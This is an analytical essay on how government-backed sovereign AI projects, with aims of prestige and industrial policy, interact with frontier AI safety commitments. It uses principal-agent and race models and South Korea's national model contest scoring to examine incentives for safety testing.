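# What happens to safety commitments when state-backed AI projects serve prestige and industrial policy

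## State-backed AI projects and the safety commitments they affect

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, dozens of governments have started paying for their own AI models, computing centres and datasets, mostly under the name of sovereign AI, an effort to depend less on foreign models, data or computing. Over the same period, the companies that build the most capable models have made safety commitments, promising to test models for serious dangers, publish how they do it, and hold back any model that is not safe enough. Laws can impose the same duties. Sovereign AI projects involve these commitments whenever a government funds, selects or promotes a developer that ought to keep them. Chavez (2024), in *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World*, called governments in this position "market participants, rather than regulators". That role gives them an interest in sales and speed as well as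 safety.

South Korea co-hosted the May 2024 summit where the best-known safety commitments appeared. In October 2026, its science ministry announced that it would also put 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) into a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*).

### What the companies promised in Seoul

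On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to a set of voluntary promises. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA has an archived copy under the same title (2024). The first signatories included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

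The signatories' first promise was to assess the risks of a model throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They are to consider the results of evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, by their own staff and by outsiders. The outsiders may be independent evaluators or the developer's "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters.

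Each signatory also agreed to set thresholds, the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and to check how close its models come to them. It agreed to explain how it chose the thresholds and to give examples. Each signatory had to publish this in a safety framework, which sets out the risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

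Deployment restraint means delaying, limiting or cancelling a release because of risk. It depends on a further promise to proceed only if the developer judges that the remaining risk will stay below its thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below them, the developer has committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The last group of promises concerns transparency, which means publishing results, rules and incidents so that outsiders can check them. Signatories agreed to report publicly on how they carry out the other promises. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit, but they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments.

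Much about these commitments depends on the developer's own judgement, because the developer picks the thresholds, decides how hard to test, and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that never tests for a particular danger will never find that a model has crossed the threshold for it, so weak testing can make a promise of restraint meaningless without anyone breaking it. Outsiders can notice this only if the developer is transparent.

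Under this scheme, the home government may test models, advise on thresholds and receive information that the public does not see. The drafters evidently saw it as a check on the company. When the developer is state-backed, the same government may also be its investor, its customer or the sponsor of the national effort, and the commitments do not address that situation.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI and to cooperate on testing, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. This would leave less of the judgement to developers, but the agreement itself did not contain any thresholds.

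### What counts as a state-backed project, and how many there are

A state-backed AI project is an AI model, data or computing project that a government funds, selects or promotes as a national effort. The most careful count, the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses a narrower definition. It includes a project only if the project has an explicit national aim, a documented government instrument (such as a contract or a named place in a national strategy) and a material contribution of money, land, tax credits or computing time. The money can be as little as $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data. The index excludes purchases of ready-made commercial AI and "strategic partnerships" backed only by a press release.

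The index leaves out the United States and China, where governments back AI on a large scale. It records each project's purpose, budget, hardware, licence and partners, but not whether anyone tests the resulting model for danger. Readers can use it to see how big the field is, but not how much of the field makes safety commitments.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 state-backed AI projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Of the 184, 41 were new since the start of 2026. Forty per cent of the countries back just one project. Spending is much more uneven, with the UAE and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, although those totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

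Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. Among the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026, the share of infrastructure was 80 per cent. The safety commitments apply directly to the roughly 60 model projects, since a data centre has no dangerous abilities to test and no release to delay. Most of the model projects whose origins are public adapt a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). As of June 2026 only 21 trained a model from scratch, though that is more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

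### The motives governments state

*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, lists four reasons governments give for backing AI projects. Governments want security, because a foreign supplier could spy on them or cut them off. They want to keep the economic value of AI at home, which involves industrial policy (public support meant to build up chosen industries). They want models that fit their own languages, laws and customs. And they want a stronger voice in negotiating international rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the reasons under national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power, and places both security and industry under national interest.

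Neither scheme has a separate category for prestige, the wish to raise a country's or a government's standing through a visible technical achievement. It falls partly under "soft power" and partly under the bid for a voice in rule-making. It is worth separating out because a launch or a ranking can satisfy it, whereas a security aim needs a system that works.

Official texts rarely separate the motives for state-backed AI projects. In April 2026 the British government launched Sovereign AI, a £500 million fund that takes stakes in start-ups and gives them free time on national supercomputers. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* lists growth, jobs, national security and less reliance on "a small number of foreign tech giants" as reasons for the fund. In the same release the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, spoke of supporting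 "strategic national champions", companies that a government favours as its representatives in an industry. Tanner and colleagues treat the promotion of national champions as one sign that industrial strategy is turning into protectionism, though most of the British fund's support is capacity-building.

The technology secretary's launch speech, *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), also appealed to national standing. She told her hosts, the self-driving company Wayve, that they were cementing Britain's place among the "top 3 countries for AI", and she praised the fund for working at the speed of venture capital. Her list of national strengths included the universities, a "pragmatic not dogmatic" approach to regulation, and the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests AI models and researches their risks. A government can therefore use a safety body to promote the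 country's strengths in AI, which is a reason not to assume that prestige and testing always conflict.

South Korea's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the National AI Strategy Committee's action plan for 2026 to 2028, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. It covers 12 strategic areas, including AI models, regulatory innovation, industrial use, culture and defence. The ministry's contest to develop a national model has similarly mixed aims. According to Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the contest is meant to end technological, cultural and economic-security dependence on global models and to produce a model of the highest world standard. The chosen teams receive chips, data and the title "K-AI company". In August 2026 the ministry announced that Epoch AI, an American research non-profit, had put all four teams' models on its list of notable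 models. Stanford University's annual AI Index uses that list to compare countries, so the announcement was partly about national rank.

The United States does the same in one sentence of its 2025 AI Action Plan, which CSET quotes. The administration predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits".

The motives that governments emphasise also shift over time. In 2024 Chavez found that protecting national languages was the most commonly stated goal of state-backed language models, and that very few governments building AI infrastructure publicly mentioned defence or intelligence, though he suspected these aims lay in the background. Park (2026) reports in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that by July 2026, fear of losing access to foreign models had sped up Seoul's push to control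 the systems that defend its critical infrastructure. Stated motives are better evidence of what a government wants credit for than of why an official approved a particular release on a particular day.

### Why a model's ability changes the stakes

CNAS finds that every sovereign model trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that shape a model's output, while Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot has 2.8 trillion. Size is a crude measure of ability, but a fortyfold gap strongly suggests a real difference. A small model that translates official documents for a Swiss canton, as one version of Switzerland's Apertus does, is very unlikely to help anyone attack a power grid. If its makers skip the tests that a frontier developer runs, the added risk may be small.

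The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier AI", which the text defines as general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under a literal reading, a company that signed them could build a mid-sized national model without having to apply them to it.

That excuse is becoming harder to defend in South Korea. The ministry's original target was about 95 per cent of the performance of leading global models. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the four teams' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of ability tests, as 47, 37, 35 and 31. After the American company Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, officials concluded that the competition had changed. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*,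 reports that the government will continue the contest and start a separate frontier programme in March 2027, which the science minister justified partly by the need to respond to cybersecurity threats. A model that can defend networks at that level can probably also attack them, and evaluations are meant to detect that kind of ability.

Stan (2026), in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*, reports that the president's 2027 budget plan nearly doubles spending on AI, chips and data centres, with another 4.7 trillion won for the model. Nam adds that the state will take equity so that the public can share in the returns. The ministry, which describes the project as an answer to national security needs, will also have a financial interest in how well the model sells.

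How a model is released matters as much as how capable it is. Chavez noted in 2024 that most sovereign models were open, which spreads a national language cheaply and wins influence abroad. SK Telecom's entry in the Korean contest, A.X K1, is also open-weight, under a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Such a model can't be recalled, so any restraint has to come before release. This hardly matters for a weak model. But the ministry wants its frontier model to compete with leading Chinese open-source models, and if it releases that model the same way, the last test before release will be the only one that can change anything.

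### Telling motive from capacity

A state-backed developer that releases a model without publishing tests for dangerous abilities may have reasons unrelated to politics, and a private start-up in the same position might well do the same. The developer may be small, and evaluation needs the same specialists and computing time as training. Most middle powers are short of both, according to Chatham House, which puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain and says that researchers who train in Britain often leave for American companies. The developer may also be new and have no safety team yet, or its model may be too weak for the tests to seem worth running.

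Some of these explanations lead to different predictions. If a lack of money limits testing, testing should improve as the budget grows. If developers test little because their model is weak, testing should appear as the model approaches the frontier. If the cause is pressure to rank highly or to export, testing should stay limited even after the budget grows and the model improves, or should shrink as a public launch approaches.

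The gap is also hard to see, because from outside, a developer that tests in private looks the same as one that does not test. The Seoul signatories may share sensitive details with their home governments instead of the public, so a national champion could give its ministry everything and publish very little. That would be a failure of transparency, possibly a defensible one, but not of evaluation.

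Two kinds of comparison can get past a bare gap:

- *The same developer or agency before and after a change of aim.* This holds staff, habits and national law roughly constant. South Korea will provide a case, because companies from the existing contest can join the frontier programme in 2027. The comparison will be lopsided, however. The contest promised each finalist 1,000 AI chips, and the new programme is expected to buy 10,000 of a newer type. If testing gets worse while resources multiply, lack of capacity cannot be the reason. If testing improves, the money, the greater danger of the model or the security aim could each explain it.
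- *Similar developers with and without state backing.* The Seoul signatories are a natural place to look, since they accepted the same text and the first 16 did so on the same day. Chavez records that the French government supported a Mistral financing round and that the Canadian government led one for Cohere. The fair comparison for either is a private company of about the same size and ability, and Google is neither.

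The second comparison has a weakness that the first mostly avoids. Governments choose which companies to back, and they may choose ones that were already careful, or already careless, for reasons unrelated to safety. State backing is also a matter of degree. Tanner and colleagues note that the US government holds a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel and has supported private AI infrastructure, and that the Chinese state steers nominally private companies to a considerable degree.

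Documents from the time of a decision can sometimes show why officials made it when comparisons cannot. For example, minutes, a contract or a scoring rule might show that officials moved a test because of a summit or an export deal. AI programmes are young and have released few such documents. Older state projects in nuclear power, aviation and spaceflight have left many more, often because inquiries collected them after accidents.

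## Why mixed aims could weaken a safety commitment, or strengthen it

A ministry that wants a high-ranking national AI model does not usually want a dangerous one. Economists have described several ways its other aims could still weaken testing, even when everyone involved means well. With different parameter values, the same economic models also show how a desire for prestige could make a developer more careful.

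### Paying for rank when safety is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied contracts between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who divides effort between several tasks. Their first example was schoolteachers. Tests can measure basic skills fairly well, but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when a fixed wage is better than pay tied to results.

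A government that backs an AI developer can compare the developer's models with those from other countries by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. Safety results are harder to judge, because a report with no alarming findings can come from a safe model or from careless testing.

In a simple version of the model, a developer puts effort e1 into benchmark rank and effort e2 into safety testing. It earns b1 for each unit of the former and b2 for each unit of the latter. The sponsor need not pay all of b2, which can also include the developer's own worry about harm, legal penalties and what customers expect. The developer's costs are

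C = ½(e1² + e2²) + γ·e1·e2

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The final term links the tasks. If γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1, work on rank makes testing more expensive, as it would if both needed the same engineers and chips. The developer adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so

b1 = e1 + γ·e2 and b2 = e2 + γ·e1

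Solving the two equations together gives

e1 = (b1 − γ·b2)/(1 − γ²) and e2 = (b2 − γ·b1)/(1 − γ²)

The reward for rank enters the formula for safety effort with a minus sign. Take γ = 0.5, hold the reward for safety at 0.4, and raise only the reward for rank:

| Reward for rank (b1) | Effort on rank (e1) | Effort on safety testing (e2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 |

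The developer has stopped testing, although its total effort has risen by half and nobody has cut the reward for safety.

More money alone does not fix this. If free chips and staff halve the developer's costs, both efforts double at every level of reward, but testing that was at zero stays at zero. To keep testing at 0.27 while the reward for rank rises to 0.8, the government has to raise the reward for safety from 0.4 to 0.6.

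It may not be able to. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's full model, the principal sees effort only through a noisy measure, and the agent dislikes uncertain pay. When two tasks do not affect each other's costs, and costs have the form above, the best reward for a task is B/(1 + r·σ²), where B is the value of one more unit of effort, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure. The noisier the measure, the weaker the best reward. If the government can't measure safety effort at all, its only way to encourage testing is to reward rank less. For the costs used here, and as long as the developer still does some testing for its own reasons, the best reward for rank is

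b1 = (B1 − γ·B2)/(1 + r·σ²·(1 − γ²))

where B1 and B2 are the values to the government of one more unit of rank effort and of safety effort. At γ = 0.5 this falls to zero once safety effort is worth twice as much as rank effort, even if the benchmark is perfectly accurate.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that when a job is worthless without its unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed fee, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. They used this result to explain why penalties for delay are rare in home renovation contracts but common in commercial construction. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can safely pay for speed. By this reasoning, a ministry that has a homeowner's difficulty specifying and checking quality would give developers a flat grant, unlike South Korea, which runs a contest that eliminates teams.

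There is plenty of evidence that strong rewards distort work. *Career Concerns and Multitasking* (Acemoglu, 2024) lists Soviet factories that met targets for the number of nails or the weight of materials by making unusable products, and Colombian soldiers who, under strong incentives, murdered civilians and dressed them as guerrillas. These cases show that people chase what a sponsor rewards, but not how strong the effect is in AI development.

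The result reverses if γ is negative, meaning that work on one task makes the other easier. At γ = −0.5, raising the reward for rank from 0.4 to 0.8 lifts safety effort from 0.80 to 1.07. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a principal should reward the measurable task more strongly in this case. Some safety testing probably works this way, since engineers who look for ways to make a model ignore its instructions will find faults that also lower its benchmark scores. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent needs chemists and secure facilities, and does little for rank. So pressure to rank highly may leave everyday reliability testing intact while reducing tests for the severe dangers that the Seoul commitments are about. Complementary tasks are not a complete protection either. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, allowed tasks to help or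 hinder one another and still found that effort can be excessively concentrated.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedies do not depend on measuring safety precisely. A principal can replace rewards with limits on what the agent may do. The nearest equivalent in an AI programme is a gate, meaning a pass-or-fail requirement that a high score elsewhere cannot offset. Suppose the government rewards rank at 0.8 but refuses any model whose developer has put less than 0.27 of effort into testing. To comply, the developer cuts its effort on rank from 0.80 to 0.67. Someone still has to check that the testing was real, but judging whether it reached a minimum is easier than setting a reward for every unit of it.

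The principal can also split the work, so that one agent does the measurable tasks for strong rewards and another does the rest for steady pay. Giving the tests to an AI safety institute, such as Britain's, follows this logic and frees the developer's engineers from choosing between the two kinds of work. But the institute's officials rarely get bonuses, so they need other reasons to work hard.

### Agencies with several missions

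Officials mostly earn fixed salaries and work for promotion, reputation and their next job. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) analyses this kind of motive, starting from an earlier model of Holmstrom's. In the model, an official's performance is the sum of talent, effort and luck. Outsiders see only the total and use it to judge talent, which decides the official's future pay. They allow for a normal amount of effort, but the official still has to supply it, because slacking would look like a lack of talent. When luck plays a large part, outsiders credit less of a good result to talent, so the official has less reason to try.

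Extra missions can reduce an official's effort. Suppose talent and luck vary equally, and the same talent helps with every task. If the official has one task, outsiders credit talent with half of any surprise in the result. With two tasks, each result moves their estimate of talent by only a third of the surprise, because they have another result to judge by. With three, it moves by a quarter. If the burden on the official depends on total effort, total effort falls in the same proportions, from 0.50 to 0.33 to 0.25, and is divided among more tasks.

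The companion paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998), applied the theory to government agencies. It concluded that pursuing several missions weakens officials' incentives, and that the damage is greater when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders do not know which one the agency is really pursuing. Agencies with several missions also receive less autonomy, while specialised officials have stronger incentives. In an AI ministry with fuzzy missions, officials who must produce a world-class model, build an export industry and keep the public safe can blame a poor ranking on caution and inadequate testing on urgency, and outsiders can't easily tell whether either excuse is true.

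Tirole (2022), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, sums up the theory as "grasp all, lose all" and warns of "mission substitution", in which an agency given new duties without new resources may move staff away from its original one. He thinks this is especially likely when the new duties are a high priority for politicians who influence the careers of the agency's leaders. An AI safety institute would face this risk if it had to help domestic companies win business as well as test their models, as would any agency with a dual mandate to promote an industry and regulate its safety.

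In the career model, total effort falls, but safety is not necessarily the mission that loses. An agency with a strong safety culture might neglect its promotional mission instead. Tirole also warned against giving central banks and competition authorities extra goals, even worthy ones such as fighting climate change. By the same reasoning, a technology ministry should not take on safety as a side duty. He and Dewatripont have argued elsewhere for separate agencies that each advocate one aim, with a referee such as the prime minister to decide between them. Tirole concedes that a single agency can settle such conflicts more easily. Separate agencies make the conflict visible, so someone has to take responsibility for the choice.

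### Rivals who trade safety for speed

Unlike the two models so far, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes competitors. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ (mu), then chooses its level of safety precautions s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

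A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team trims its precautions by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. It also loses ε/n, because it now runs a greater risk in the races it would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

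s = μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. If there are two teams and enmity drops to 0.5, both take all possible precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. In the two-team case with full enmity, the chance of disaster is one half when the teams know no one's capabilities, and two thirds when they know either their own or everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and so does a leader with a rival close behind. A public league table of national models shows teams everyone's capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.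 In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

State backing could change several of these numbers. Governments that want prestige probably mind a rival's success more than companies do, which raises e. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, argues that support for national champions makes an arms race more likely. His example is the Paris summit of February 2025, where French officials spent much of their effort promoting Mistral and attracting capital, while the earlier British and South Korean summits had stressed safety and shared rules. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, use a diagram of causes and effects to argue that arms races may follow if governments start to base decisions on their AI power relative to an adversary's. The diagram covers chips, electricity, water and skilled workers, so it supports the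 claim that rivalry drives investment but has no bearing on whether rivalry reduces testing.

The race model also assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first. Most state-backed models trail far behind the frontier, so their developers would gain no decisive advantage by finishing a month earlier. The race model fits better inside a national contest, where elimination is a real loss, or in a frontier programme like the one South Korea plans for 2027.

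### How prestige could protect safety

Armstrong and colleagues give a team the same payoff of 0 whether it or a rival causes the disaster. For a government that cares about its standing this looks wrong. If a national model that ministers have praised on television fails badly in public, the embarrassment falls mostly on them. Suppose, then, that a team which causes a disaster ends up with −d, where d is the cost of disgrace. Armstrong and colleagues did not include such a term, but repeating their calculation with this one change gives

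s = (d + μ·(1 + d)/n)/(e + d), up to a maximum of 1

When d is zero, this is the original formula. With μ = 1, it gives these safety levels:

| Enmity (e) | Cost of disgrace (d) | Safety with two teams | Safety with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

A prestige motive probably raises both the enmity between rivals and the damage disgrace would do to them. If it raises only enmity, safety falls by half. If disgrace matters as much as the prize, two fierce rivals are as careful as two mild ones, and five fierce rivals are more careful than five mild ones that fear no disgrace.

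The size of d depends on how much standing the state would lose in a disaster and on how likely the public is to connect the disaster with the project. The public quickly learns who built an airliner that crashes, but if a criminal downloads an open-weight model and uses it to plan an attack, investigators may never identify the model. The harm may also come after the minister who approved the release has left office. Concern for prestige should therefore protect much better against sudden, public failures than against slow or hidden ones.

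A government can also avoid disgrace by keeping a failure quiet. Fear of embarrassment may lead officials to test thoroughly in private and publish little. Acemoglu describes American job-training centres whose funding depended on results. They reported good outcomes at once and delayed reporting bad ones in the hope that they would improve. An AI developer could report its safety results the same way.

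In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), the political scientist Lilach Gilady argues that states sometimes buy things because they are expensive, much as people buy luxury goods. Her examples include showy space programmes, weapons that countries do not need, and a cheap fighter plane whose low price put buyers off. On this account, a government that wants prestige has little reason to pay for safety testing that nobody sees, but more reason to fund a public testing institute well, because other governments can see and envy it. The British technology secretary's speech, which counted the AI Security Institute among the country's strengths, fits this reading.

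Foreign customers can give a developer a more practical reason for care, because it loses sales if they insist on a safety certificate it doesn't have. A certificate also eases the measurement problem by giving customers something specific to ask for when a sponsor cannot grade safety itself. In the multitask example, if export demand raised the reward for safety from 0.4 to 0.6, testing would return to 0.27 even with strong rewards for rank.

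Tirole describes work with Dewatripont which found that, when prices are flexible, tougher competition leaves sellers' ethical choices unchanged, because a seller that cuts corners wins more customers but earns less on each. When prices are fixed, competition raises standards if buyers prefer ethical sellers, and lowers them only if unethical behaviour attracts customers. AI models that anyone can download for free resemble the fixed-price case, since their price is always zero. Some users will prefer a carefully tested model, but others will prefer one that refuses fewer requests, so competition could raise or lower safety standards.

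Another weakness of certificates is that buyers mainly pay to protect themselves. A hospital wants a model that does not leak patient records. It has much less reason to pay to stop a stranger from using the same model to attack another country's power grid. Export demand could therefore improve privacy and reliability without doing much to reduce severe risks.

A company pays the whole cost of a safety test but bears only part of the harm that the test prevents. A government answers to many of the other people who would suffer, so it has reason to value the test more highly. It can lend computing time, and its security services may know things about weapons that no start-up does. It can also fund another six months of work, while a company that is running out of cash may have to release a model on schedule. Whether officials use these advantages depends on whether they get credit for doing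 so. If a president judges a ministry on the country's rank in AI, the ministry may leave them unused.

### Predictions that separate the two views

People who think mixed aims weaken safety and those who think they protect it can accept the same equations but disagree about the quantities in them, mainly whether pursuing a high rank competes with testing for resources and how damaging a traceable failure would be. Weak AI models are poor evidence for either side, so the comparisons below are most useful for models that could do serious harm.

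- **Effort after a change in rewards.** Suppose a programme starts to reward rank more and leaves the reward for testing alone. If the two tasks compete, testing should take a smaller share of staff and computing time, even if the budget grows. In the worked example it falls from half of all effort to a fifth and then to nothing, however much money the sponsor adds. If prestige protects safety, the share should hold steady or rise.
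- **What happens near a launch.** If a public date creates pressure, developers should shorten tests or release models before the results arrive. If officials fear embarrassment more than delay, some launches should slip after a bad result, most readily where a failure would be public. One delay proves little. A long series of launches in which bad results never moved the date would count heavily against the protective view.
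- **Which dangers developers test for.** Fear of disgrace and demand from buyers should produce careful tests for failures that customers or journalists would notice, and fewer for misuse by strangers. Equally careful tests for both would suggest that a law or a security aim is responsible.
- **The difference between private and published results.** A developer that mainly protects its standing should publish good results quickly and bad ones late or never. Inquiries and outside testers can reveal this afterwards, when their findings can be set beside what the developer released at the time.
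- **What an independent tester finds.** If rewards for rank distort testing, a tester whose staff gain nothing from the ranking should find serious problems that the developer missed or played down. If prestige already makes the developer careful, the same tester should find little that is new.

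## What national AI programmes score and reward

A government that wants its national AI model to be both high-ranking and safe has to decide how much weight to give each. South Korea's science ministry has done this with points in a knock-out contest between companies to build a national model, which it has run since 2025. After a dispute with one of the losers, it published every team's total score. The published points are detailed enough to estimate how much a team could gain by making its model safer or lose by neglecting safety.

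### Aims, rounds and support

The ministry launched the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other developers build on. The project aims for 95 per cent of the leading models' performance, so its target rises whenever they improve. In August 2026 the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index scored 60.7 (Ahn, 2026, *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*). The four Korean entries reached 51 to 77 per cent of that score.

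Officials still fear losing access to foreign models. In *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, Nam (2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, vice-chairman of the president's AI strategy council, warned that American export controls on the strongest models could return at any time. The United States imposed such controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June.

The ministry started with five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to judge them every six months and drop the weakest until two remained at the end of 2026, then back those two for another year.

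It has raised each team's chip allowance at each stage, from the equivalent of about 500 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2025 to 768 in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half (Kim 2026, *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation*). Han and Kim (2026), in *Second Round of Dokpamo*, put the cost of leasing the latest batch at about 40 billion won (some $30 million) per team.

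The three teams that survived the August 2026 round all get the same support, regardless of rank. The fourth was eliminated, and in Money Today's *'National Representative AI' Selection Competition 'Dokpamo', Major Overhaul Next Year?* (2026), Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, ruled out giving it special help. Teams therefore had much more to gain from avoiding last place than from finishing first.

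### January 2026: Naver Cloud fails on originality

In the first round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten outside experts for 35 and users for 25. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* breaks down the 40 benchmark points. Ten came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body, which covered mathematics, reasoning, long texts, reliability and safety. Another 20 came from 13 widely used tests, and the last ten from a comparison with a target model. Each team seems to have set its own target, which may help to explain why both LG and Upstage got full marks on the comparison. LG came first overall with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7.

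The ministry dropped NC AI and Naver Cloud. It dropped Naver Cloud under a rule, separate from the points, that required models to be original. Naver's model used video and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen, which turn video and sound into numbers the model can process. The company had left the encoders' weights (the learned settings) unchanged, as it disclosed in its technical report. According to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a translation of the ministry's briefing, Naver later argued that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small. By then the evaluation had closed, and the ministry ignored the explanation.

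The originality rule had technical, policy and ethical parts:

- The technical part required a team to design its model and train it from scratch.
- The policy part required that no foreign licence limit Korean control of the model.
- The ethical part required openness about sources and respect for open-source licences.

Here "ethical" meant giving credit and obeying licences, and did not cover what the model might help someone do. Only failing the technical requirement led to anyone's removal. Ryu said that experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom cited their references, but that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail them.

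Enforcing it left the ministry with three teams instead of the four it had planned to keep. It opened a call for a replacement, promised the newcomer the same chips and the same length of time, and adjusted the timetable. Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 staff, won the place. Lee reports that the change of plan led to criticism of the contest's fairness. Naver had also signed the Seoul commitments, but no published item in the scoring gave a team credit for signing.

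### August 2026: where the 100 points went

The split between benchmarks, experts and users stayed the same in the second round, but the ministry changed what went into each part. It replaced most of the January benchmarks with the Artificial Analysis index, which was worth 25 points. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists seven fields in the NIA test, now worth 15 points: mathematics, knowledge, long-text understanding, safety, reliability, Korean and following instructions.

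The experts could award up to 35 points, with 10 for development strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the model's wider effects and the team's planned contribution to the country's AI industry (Seo, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). They also checked that each model met the minimum standard of originality. Forty-nine representatives of AI start-ups then awarded up to 15 points as professional users, and 185 members of the public awarded up to 10.

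| Part of the score | Maximum | Best team | Average | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International index | 25 | 11.9 | 9.48 | 11.9 |
| Korean test (NIA) | 15 | 13.4 | 13.05 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.5 | 28.75 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.53 | 8.4 |
| Public | 10 | 7.6 | 7.03 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 65.8 |

SK Telecom finished on 70.6, Upstage on 69.9 and LG on 69.0. Motif led on the international index but came last on everything else, so the ministry eliminated it. Officials gave more weight to whether people and companies could use the models than to international rank.

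### What safety was worth

The published breakdown gives a single figure for the Korean test and no weights for its fields. If the seven fields counted equally, safety was worth about 2.1 of the test's 15 points, out of 100 overall, though the real weight may be higher or lower. The same assumption gives 2 points for January, when the test was worth 10 points and had five reported fields. Between the two rounds, the ministry raised the weight of the experts' item on wider effects from 10 to 15 after calls for closer attention to originality and usability, while the weight of safety seems to have stayed about the same.

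Safety was worth 2.1 points in the Korean test in August, too few to eliminate any team. LG finished third, 3.2 points ahead of Motif, so it would still have gone through with a zero on safety. Safety would have had to make up more than a fifth of the test for a zero to eliminate the third-placed team.

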